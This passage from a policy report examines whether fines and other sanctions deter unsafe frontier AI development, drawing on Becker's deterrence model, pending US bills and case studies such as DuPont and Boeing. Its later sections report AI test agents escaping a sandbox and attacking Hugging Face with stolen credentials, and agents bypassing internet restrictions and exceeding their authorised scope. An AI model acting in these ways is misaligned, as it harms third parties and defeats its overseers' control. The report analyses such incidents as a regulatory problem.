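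The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead adapt the American rule that a company is criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. Diamantis would treat an AI system's conduct in much the same way if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Existing criminal laws would then apply.

Slabe has three objections to Diamantis's rule. First, the quality of the company's safeguards wouldn't affect its guilt. Second, most crimes require a state of mind, which an AI system doesn't have. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but a prosecutor might need an expensive technical investigation to prove the pattern. Third, the prosecutor would have to fit the system's behaviour into the definition of a particular crime, whereas Slabe's offence requires only harm and a connection to the company's system.

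His first objection is the strongest, because a company that did everything it reasonably could doesn't deserve the same conviction as one that skipped a required review. But Diamantis's rule could cover more incidents. Breaking into a computer can be a crime even if it does little damage, so the rule might have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Whether Slabe's proposal would have covered the attack depends on where Congress set the threshold for harm.

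If the unreviewed model in the review example caused serious harm, the developer would have to explain why it skipped a review that its rival carried out, and its defence would probably fail. Slabe expects convictions to be rare and hopes the offence will change how the industry treats risk. Because the offence doesn't cover near misses, Congress would still need a separate penalty for skipping the review.

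### Escalating from advice to suspension

A regulator with several sanctions also has to choose which to use first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion and becoming stricter only if the company doesn't cooperate. The regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation of the licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid because the regulator should deal with most cases at the bottom.

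Severe sanctions make mild ones work, because a company that knows the regulator can close it down has a good reason to take advice seriously. The regulator also needs sanctions in between. If it can only send a letter or close the company, it will rarely dare to close it, and companies will realise this. American state regulators could have this problem even without a power to suspend, since they have almost nothing between a $1 million fine and a long court case.

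Escalation suits easy duties, such as filing a report, that companies may neglect out of confusion. It also costs the regulator less than fighting every company in court. The Kill Switch Act would similarly forgive minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. It also describes a range of measures, from slowing a system down to disabling one ability, suspending the system and shutting it down. The choice of measure depends on how severe and immediate the danger is, while Ayres and Braithwaite's steps depend mostly on how the company responds.

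In a race, increasing penalties step by step can take too long. If advice, a warning, a fine and a prosecution each took two weeks, which would be remarkably fast, a suspension would come after eight weeks, when the developer had used up a six-week lead. A developer that expected only advice for a first breach could also plan to skip one important review and behave well afterwards. For deliberate breaches that save a great deal of time, the regulator should therefore start with a large fine or a suspension, even if the developer has a clean record.

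### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By the start of December, Congress had passed none of the federal bills described here. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would impose stricter duties on larger companies. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual outside audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need continuing assessments by a licensed organisation. That organisation would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. In the review example, these checks might deter developers more than the fine, which would be only $42 million for one violation lasting six weeks.

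The FRONTIER Act's future is uncertain. Its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a version that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. Trahan now wants to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

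The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. The bill's emergency powers apply only to incidents outside structured testing, so they may not cover one like the attack on Hugging Face.

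Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the board would set enforceable standards and that fines could reach $250,000 per violation per day. The board might be able to require a six-week review from every developer, including those that never promised one. But the fine for one violation over six weeks could reach only $10.5 million.

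Anthropic's bill was an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would allow a suspension only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. In the review example, skipping the review adds half a percentage point to the chance of a $200 billion accident, and the developer would surely argue that this isn't an imminent risk. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

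Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for fines that depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. That would bring American law closer to the European approach, although the effect would depend on the percentage.

| Bill | Maximum daily fine | One violation over six weeks | Who could stop a model | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order | $84 million or $840 million | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee, 26 November |
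| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $1 million, or $10 million for disobeying an emergency order | $42 million or $420 million | Secretary of Commerce | Trahan is rewriting it, 1 December |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 | $10.5 million | Not reported | No committee vote scheduled, 8 October |
| Anthropic's draft | Not reported | Not reported | A federal judge | Private draft, 5 November |

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump, who has rejected calls to slow AI development, could veto a bill.

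## What penalties have done in other industries

Regulators have fined polluters, unsafe employers and monopolists for decades, which gives researchers far more to study than the short history of AI penalties. Researchers can compare a company's conduct before and after a fine, or companies close to a punished one with companies further away. None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, so whether a result applies to AI depends partly on what caused it.

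### Certainty and severity

In Becker's inequality, doubling the detection probability has the same effect as doubling the fine. Research on ordinary crime contradicts this. The criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Durlauf and Nagin find very substantial evidence that certainty deters, but little evidence that harsher punishments have a strong effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for American lawmakers, makes the same point.

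In the review example, a $1.1 billion fine with a 50% chance of detection and a $5.5 billion fine with a 10% chance both carry an expected penalty of $550 million. If Nagin's finding also applies to AI developers, the smaller, likelier fine would probably deter the developer more.

But this research is about individuals, and the punishment is often prison. Adding two years to a ten-year sentence may make little difference to someone who doesn't expect to be caught. Raising a fine from $1 million to $1 billion is a much bigger change, and a company has staff who can assess it. So studies of street crime don't show that the size of a corporate fine hardly matters.

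Evidence about companies themselves is more limited. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. They separately analysed changes in the law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy, and combinations of these. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. The researchers favour an approach like Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation.

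Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies, which is a fair point for sceptics, but the studies may have been too few or too different from each other to reveal an effect. Schell-Busey and colleagues ask researchers to define corporate crime more clearly and to evaluate specific programmes. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) calls their work diligent but sees limits in most of its tests, even though their work favours Braithwaite's own approach. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has low confidence in the Schell-Busey article and high confidence in a longer report by largely the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014).

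An average of 58 studies also mixes very different offences and penalties, so studies of a single industry can show more clearly why a penalty worked or failed.

### Fines that reach the neighbours

The best evidence that fining one company deters others comes from water pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how American plants responded when regulators fined one of them for discharging too much. One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and most of that reduction came from plants that had not been fined. They attribute the drop to the regulator's reputation, since the other plants learned that it was willing to impose fines.

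Violations were already rare before the two-thirds reduction, with about 98 percent of plants complying with one of the main limits. If 2 percent of plants were breaking the rules, a two-thirds reduction would lower that to about 0.7 percent. Most of these plants probably could comply at a modest cost and needed only a reminder. A fine may deter much less when breaking the rules is worth $500 million.

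There are few frontier developers, so news of a fine would reach all of them at once. They also deal with the same regulators year after year, which gives those regulators time to build a reputation for toughness. But regulators can measure a plant's discharges against a fixed limit, and they have no such measurement for the safety of an AI model. A developer that hears of a rival's fine may therefore not know whether its own conduct is any better.

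Other companies can also draw the wrong lesson from a fine. If California fined a developer $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, for a breach that had earned it hundreds of millions, its rivals would learn that the state enforces the law and that breaking it is cheap.

Publicity can have a similar effect to a fine. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties, using a threshold of $40,000 (Johnson 2022). A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to appear in a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference to measure how the publicity affected other employers.

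After an OSHA press release, workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Injuries also fell. A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release.

Researchers can observe violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspects, so the comparison could be misleading if a press release changed which workplaces the agency inspected. Johnson analyses this problem in an appendix. Employers improved safety only where they faced a threat of union action, which suggests that they feared their own staff's reaction more than embarrassment.

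Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they are scarce and rivals are keen to hire them. A publicised penalty might therefore make it harder for a frontier developer to recruit, as Amodei's remarks about recruits would suggest. But many of these employees own shares in the company and gain when it releases a model early. The press already covers frontier developers closely, too, so an official announcement would add less to what the public knows than it did for an obscure factory. It would add most when the public doesn't yet know about a breach, for example when a developer skipped a review but no accident followed.

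### DuPont's calculation in 1984

Penalties can also come too late to influence a decision. DuPont made Teflon using PFOA, a toxic chemical that builds up in the body. In 1984 it learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Its executives met to decide whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on and more than doubled production.

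*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs this decision from internal documents that came out in lawsuits. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total they value at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. It was clearly worth buying for society, because they put the harm to health at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearby.

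DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, including the estimated cost of medical monitoring and a health study, but it paid most of this in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, the total was worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. The largest payment, a $670 million settlement in 2017, was worth about $31 million.

The company therefore had a financial reason to buy the incinerator only if

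detection probability × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means a probability above about 19 percent. If DuPont had paid the whole $1.1 billion in 2017, the necessary probability would have been about 36 percent.

Executives can't have known these sums in advance. Shapira and Zingales assume they did, to show that even an accurate forecast might not have changed the decision. But company insiders called PFOA their "number one legal issue", so they seem to have expected a large bill if the facts came out.

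The two researchers can't prove that DuPont thought its chance of being held liable was below 19 percent, but they argue that its liability depended on four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' side. The victims obtained candid emails that DuPont's staff hadn't expected anyone to find. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study that linked PFOA to disease. If each event had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent.

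This argument is weaker than the rest of the study. Almost any outcome looks improbable after someone lists all the steps that led to it, and other lawyers or scientists might have exposed DuPont in another way. Evidence from the whole industry is stronger. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies an amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of possible risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a great deal of information about possible risks.

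DuPont is also a single case, and Shapira and Zingales don't claim to show how common such decisions are. They chose DuPont because a rich company with a good reputation seemed unlikely to behave this way. Since they first published the argument in 2017, other researchers have tested parts of it, for example by studying corporate misconduct in towns that lost their newspaper.

The case supports both sides of the argument about penalties and profits. Stopping PFOA production would have put about $1.1 billion of profits at risk, so $100 million of expected sanctions couldn't have persuaded DuPont to stop, even if it had been certain to pay. But the sanctions could have persuaded DuPont to buy the incinerator if they had been more likely or come sooner, which fits the defenders' argument about single safety steps.

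Delay also weakens the deterrent effect of fines on AI developers. In the review example, the fine needed to deter a developer at a one-in-ten chance of detection rises from $5 billion to more than $8 billion if the developer expects to pay five years later and could earn 10 percent a year on the money. Shapira and Zingales suggest changing the rules on the interest that courts add for the period before a judgment. If the developer owed 10 percent interest from the day of the breach, it would gain nothing by delaying the case.

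Executives may care about delay even more than shareholders do, because they may be gone before a penalty arrives. By 2003, when the press began to take an interest in PFOA, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. By contrast, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the victim noticed within days, and the executives responsible for testing were still in their jobs. An AI developer can't usually count on twenty years without scrutiny after a visible accident, although it might after skipping a review that nobody outside the company knows about.

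The most useful parallel with AI developers is how companies control information. DuPont's staff attended workshops on what not to write down, and its executives refused to pay for a health study in 1991, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales conclude that larger sanctions can make companies hide more, which is consistent with Arlen's warning about companies that have a reason not to look for problems. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own tests, so a larger fine without audits or whistleblowers could lead them to hide more too.

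### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait when they were late. After four weeks, six nurseries chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The six dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

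| Late pickups per nursery per week | Nurseries with the fine | Nurseries without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

When nurseries began fining parents 10 shekels for collecting their children late, lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had felt guilty about taking advantage of a generous teacher, until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The other is that before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and the nursery might have expelled their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was quite mild.

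The experiment is small, and later evidence is mixed. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described a similar nursery to people in an online survey and asked how late they would be. In their initial results, fines reduced how late people expected to be, and people's moral view of lateness didn't change in the way the first explanation predicts. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, so this doesn't overturn the Haifa result, but it does make it risky to treat that result as a general law. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

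The second explanation fits frontier developers better. A developer that skips a safety step today faces vague threats, including lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. If a legislature sets a maximum penalty of $1 million and makes it the only remedy, the developer learns that the worst outcome is trivial. A statute can avoid this by preserving other remedies, such as injunctions and disgorgement.

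Guilt may also matter, because companies consist of people. An engineer can object that skipping a review is wrong and illegal. But if the company comes to see the fine as a fee, a manager can answer that the fine is already in the budget. Unlike the parents, a developer usually has some chance of escaping the penalty, so its expected cost is often less than the stated fine.

### Fines on large technology companies

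Apple's dispute with the Dutch competition authority is a clear example of a company treating a fine as a price. In 2021 the authority ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems. When Apple missed the deadline, the authority fined it €5 million a week until the total reached the €50 million limit. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said Apple essentially preferred paying the fines to complying. The authority accepted Apple's new terms in June 2022, after starting to prepare a further order.

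Apple probably held out to protect its commission on app sales. Giving way to dating apps in one small country could encourage other developers and governments to ask for the same thing. If so, holding out was worth much more to Apple than the revenue from Dutch dating apps, and €5 million a week was unlikely to outweigh that gain. The weekly sum was also tiny relative to Apple's sales, but as we saw with the speeding ticket, that ratio is a poor guide to whether a penalty deters.

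Larger threats seem to have had more effect on Apple. After fining Apple €500 million in April 2025, the European Commission could have added daily payments if the company didn't change its App Store rules within 60 days. Apple announced new terms on the day the deadline expired, a response that the fine alone had not produced. City AM reports that similar conduct continued later that year, so the new terms don't prove that Apple had complied.

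Google's record is harder to interpret. The Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. It fined Google again in 2018 over the Android operating system, in 2019 over an advertising service, and in September 2025 over advertising technology. The 2025 fine was €2.95 billion. An EU court annulled the 2019 fine, of €1.49 billion, in 2024. The four fines don't establish that deterrence failed completely, because they concerned different products and much of the conduct began before Google was first fined, so it can't show how the company responded to being punished.

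After the European Commission fined it in 2017, Google changed its shopping results to let rival services bid for places. Nine years later, the two still disagree about how Google ranks competing services. Nobody can know what Google would have done without the fines, and it may have dropped other plans that regulators never heard about. The record is good evidence that the fines didn't end Google's dominance or its disputes with the Commission, but poor evidence of how many breaches they prevented.

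These cases are unusually relevant to frontier AI in one way, because Google is itself a frontier developer. The companies are few, their products are visible and they deal with the same regulators repeatedly. But favouring one's own service is a continuing practice, which a regulator can order a company to stop years later, whereas a skipped containment review is over in six weeks. The shopping case took seven years from opening to decision and another seven until the EU's highest court upheld the fine, which in AI would be long enough for many generations of models to be released and replaced.

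### Cheating when customers have a choice

Race models predict that rivalry makes companies less careful, and car exhaust tests in New York State provide direct evidence of this. Private garages carry out the tests, and a garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, worth thousands of dollars a year, to a more lenient garage nearby.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 emissions tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Cars in those areas may simply have been cleaner, so the paper also compared tests by how easy they were to manipulate. For cars built before 1996, mechanics measured the exhaust and could cheat by testing a cleaner car instead. Newer cars had a computer that reported faults. Competition increased leniency most for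 the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, as one would expect if garages were cheating.

Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient. New garages were more lenient than established ones because they had few customers and a high risk of closing. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

Bennett and colleagues show that competition can raise the gain from breaking a rule. They infer cheating from the pattern of passes, since nobody watched the tests, and they don't measure the effect of a fine. Tightening the standard may not help much on its own. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when the state introduced stricter limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed at once.

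Other researchers have found the opposite, that competition reduces misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, by Chen, Tian and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of public companies in many industries. They measured competitive threat by how much each company's rivals were changing their products, and found less misconduct where the threat was greater. Large tariff cuts, which suddenly increased foreign competition, were also followed by less misconduct. The researchers think that competition disciplines lazy managers and that customers can punish a badly behaved company more easily when they have alternatives. In their data, misconduct hurt a company's later performance only if the company faced competitive pressure.

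As usual in such research, the study could count only the misconduct that someone discovered. Its figures would look the same if competition also made companies better at hiding misconduct. Still, the two findings can both be right, because customers want different things. A driver with a dirty engine wants the garage to cheat, since the smoke mostly harms other people, whereas a customer who buys a faulty heater is harmed directly and will go elsewhere next time.

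Frontier AI has some of each. Businesses don't want the AI models they buy to leak their data, so competition may well improve that kind of safety. The containment review is closer to the exhaust test. If the developer skips it, customers get the new model six weeks earlier, but an escaped model may attack a company that isn't a customer. Customers also can't see whether the developer did the review. Competition is most likely to weaken this kind of safety, so this is where penalties are most needed.

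If AI companies behave like new garages, a newcomer with few customers and little time left may be the most tempted to cut a review short. American state laws, however, put most of their duties on large developers, partly to spare small ones the cost. A regulator could keep paperwork light for small companies and still apply the most important safety rules to any company with a sufficiently dangerous model.

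### Boeing's 737 MAX

Most of these problems arose together at Boeing. The company had one serious rival, Airbus, which launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It promised airlines that pilots who flew the older 737 would need little extra training for the new version, the 737 MAX.

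The larger engines affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. Faulty sensor data triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software. As a result, the FAA's training report and airlines' manuals left the software out.

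In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge for about $2.5 billion. It paid $1.77 billion of that to airlines and $500 million to the families of crash victims, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A penalty equal to the gain does little to deter a company that thinks it might not be caught, and this fraud came to light only after two planes had crashed.

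The crashes cost Boeing far more than the settlement did. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and by January 2020 the company expected the total cost to exceed $18 billion. On these figures, avoiding the training made financial sense only if managers thought the chance of such a disaster was below about 1.3 percent, which they very probably did. The threat of an enormous loss couldn't make them careful about a danger they didn't believe in, and it could fail in the same way with an AI developer that is confident in its unreviewed model.

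Under the settlement, Boeing promised to improve its compliance programme and report to the Justice Department for three years. Two days before that period ended, in January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the company reached a new deal worth more than $1.1 billion that let it avoid a conviction. The judge dismissed the charge that November.

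The missing bolts were a manufacturing failure, and the 2021 case was about deceiving a regulator, so the accident doesn't prove that Boeing repeated its offence. But Boeing's safety problems continued under a three-year agreement that gave it strong reason to be careful. The new agreement raised the total criminal penalty to $487.2 million, twice the original gain, which would be enough to deter if the chance of detection were above one in two.

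The FAA used a more direct sanction after the panel blew off, limiting Boeing to 38 of the jets a month until the agency was satisfied with the quality of the work. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing needed higher production to recover its losses and compete with Airbus, so the limit withheld what the company wanted most until safety improved.

A regulator could use a similar method in AI by limiting how widely a developer may offer its next model until it has fixed its testing. Both industries have few companies, fierce rivalry and accidents that make headlines. But the FAA has decades of technical standards, approves each type of aircraft before anyone may sell it, and can send inspectors into the factory. An AI regulator would have to decide what counts as a safe model before it could lift a restriction.

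## Judging whether penalties work on AI developers

Researchers could measure how fines affect polluters because regulators had imposed so many. There is almost no comparable data on frontier AI developers. By early December 2026, regulators had questioned developers, demanded documents and taken OpenAI to court, but there was no public record of a fine for neglecting the safety of a frontier model.

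### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the cases stem from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox. Its agents got out through a software vulnerability, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

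On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company had never confirmed that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. Fifteen states joined in demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The attack is little evidence of whether AI penalties deter developers, because SB 53 arguably didn't cover it and the European Commission couldn't fine anyone under the AI Act until August. Only general laws, such as consumer protection laws, already applied.

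### Two complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. The law took effect in January 2026. The state attorney general enforces it, so the Midas Project can only publish its case and hope he acts.

The first complaint, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI released it as part of an effort to regain its lead in AI coding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them.

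OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of the group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the second complaint, which came in September. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on a preview of GPT-5.6, on GPT-5.6 itself or on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which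 the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

The second complaint is easier to check, because anyone can look for the tiers. Assigning a tier takes little paperwork and a missing one is easy to spot, but a $1 million fine might still not be enough to deter the breach. The framework attaches safety measures to each tier, so a high rating could cost OpenAI much more than the paperwork. OpenAI may also believe that its older assessments are enough, in which case clearer rules would help more than a larger fine. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

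### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026, subpoenaed the company in October and sued on 16 November.

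The suit relies on two general laws instead of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who uses the internet, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments.

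The two claims give developers different incentives. Part of the first claim depends on what OpenAI told people, so a developer that promised less would be less exposed to it. The nuisance claim depends on the danger, which a developer can reduce only by testing more safely.

The changes to OpenAI's operations that Bonta wants the court to order may matter more than the civil penalties. The disgorgement he seeks could be hard to calculate, because the agents ran on experimental models and the court would have to trace any gain from careless testing to products OpenAI sold later.

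OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. Other developers have had similar incidents, but this doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. Singling out one developer could still weaken general deterrence, because the others may conclude that the state sues only after the most famous incident.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's openness. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. OpenAI also says it has created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

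### The European Union's questions

*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A second round followed in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices after the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

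Some news reports call this an investigation. But in November Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing. Some say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

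If courts accept the official's view, the Act has the weakness of any rule that punishes only escapes. If one careless test in a hundred led to an escape, and every escape brought a $600 million fine, the expected penalty would be only $6 million per careless test. The developer in the review example, however, released its model, so the Act would apply to that model if it were on sale in the EU.

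### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also wants senior executives to testify. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be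 liable for harm when agents in their cybersecurity tests hack someone. That is his opinion, and the agency hasn't accused either company of breaking the law.

### A record without fines

| Case | Stage in early December 2026 | Known penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI | Allegations by a private group | None |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Two rounds of requests for information | None |
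| FTC probe of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Investigation, with subpoenas | None |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November, no ruling | None |

At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, mainly for allegedly harming children and giving dangerous advice. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These cases could make developers more careful in general, but they concern what a chatbot told people, so a fine would be only indirect evidence about containment.

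The lack of fines doesn't yet show that enforcement has failed. The EU's powers were only four months old in December, and its record under an older law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that fines take time. The EU has supervised large online platforms under that law since 2023 and has reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases, but it has fined only three companies (Temu, AliExpress and X), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call this too timid. The Commission answers that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. It recently closed one case against Meta in return for concessions.

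The number of fines is a poor measure of deterrence. A regulator may issue no fines because it is weak or because companies comply before it has to fine them. We have to look at what the companies do to tell which.

### What developers did without being fined

OpenAI slowed down several times without a fine or a court order. In August it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, The Next Web reports, while research and customer products continued. In September, after an agent in training had got past restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents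 in which agents had probed US government websites, so the trigger isn't certain. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November, it announced a later six-week training delay.

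Meta also disclosed a breakout that summer, but it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. But he also said, according to ETV Bharat, that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### Why they slowed down

Fear of fines probably explains little of this. In the two-firm calculation, falling six weeks behind costs a company $900 million, so falling two weeks behind would cost about $300 million if the loss grows in proportion to the delay. That is 300 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The European maximum in the example is $600 million. Avoiding that fine alone would justify the pause only if pausing cut the chance of paying it by at least 50 percentage points.

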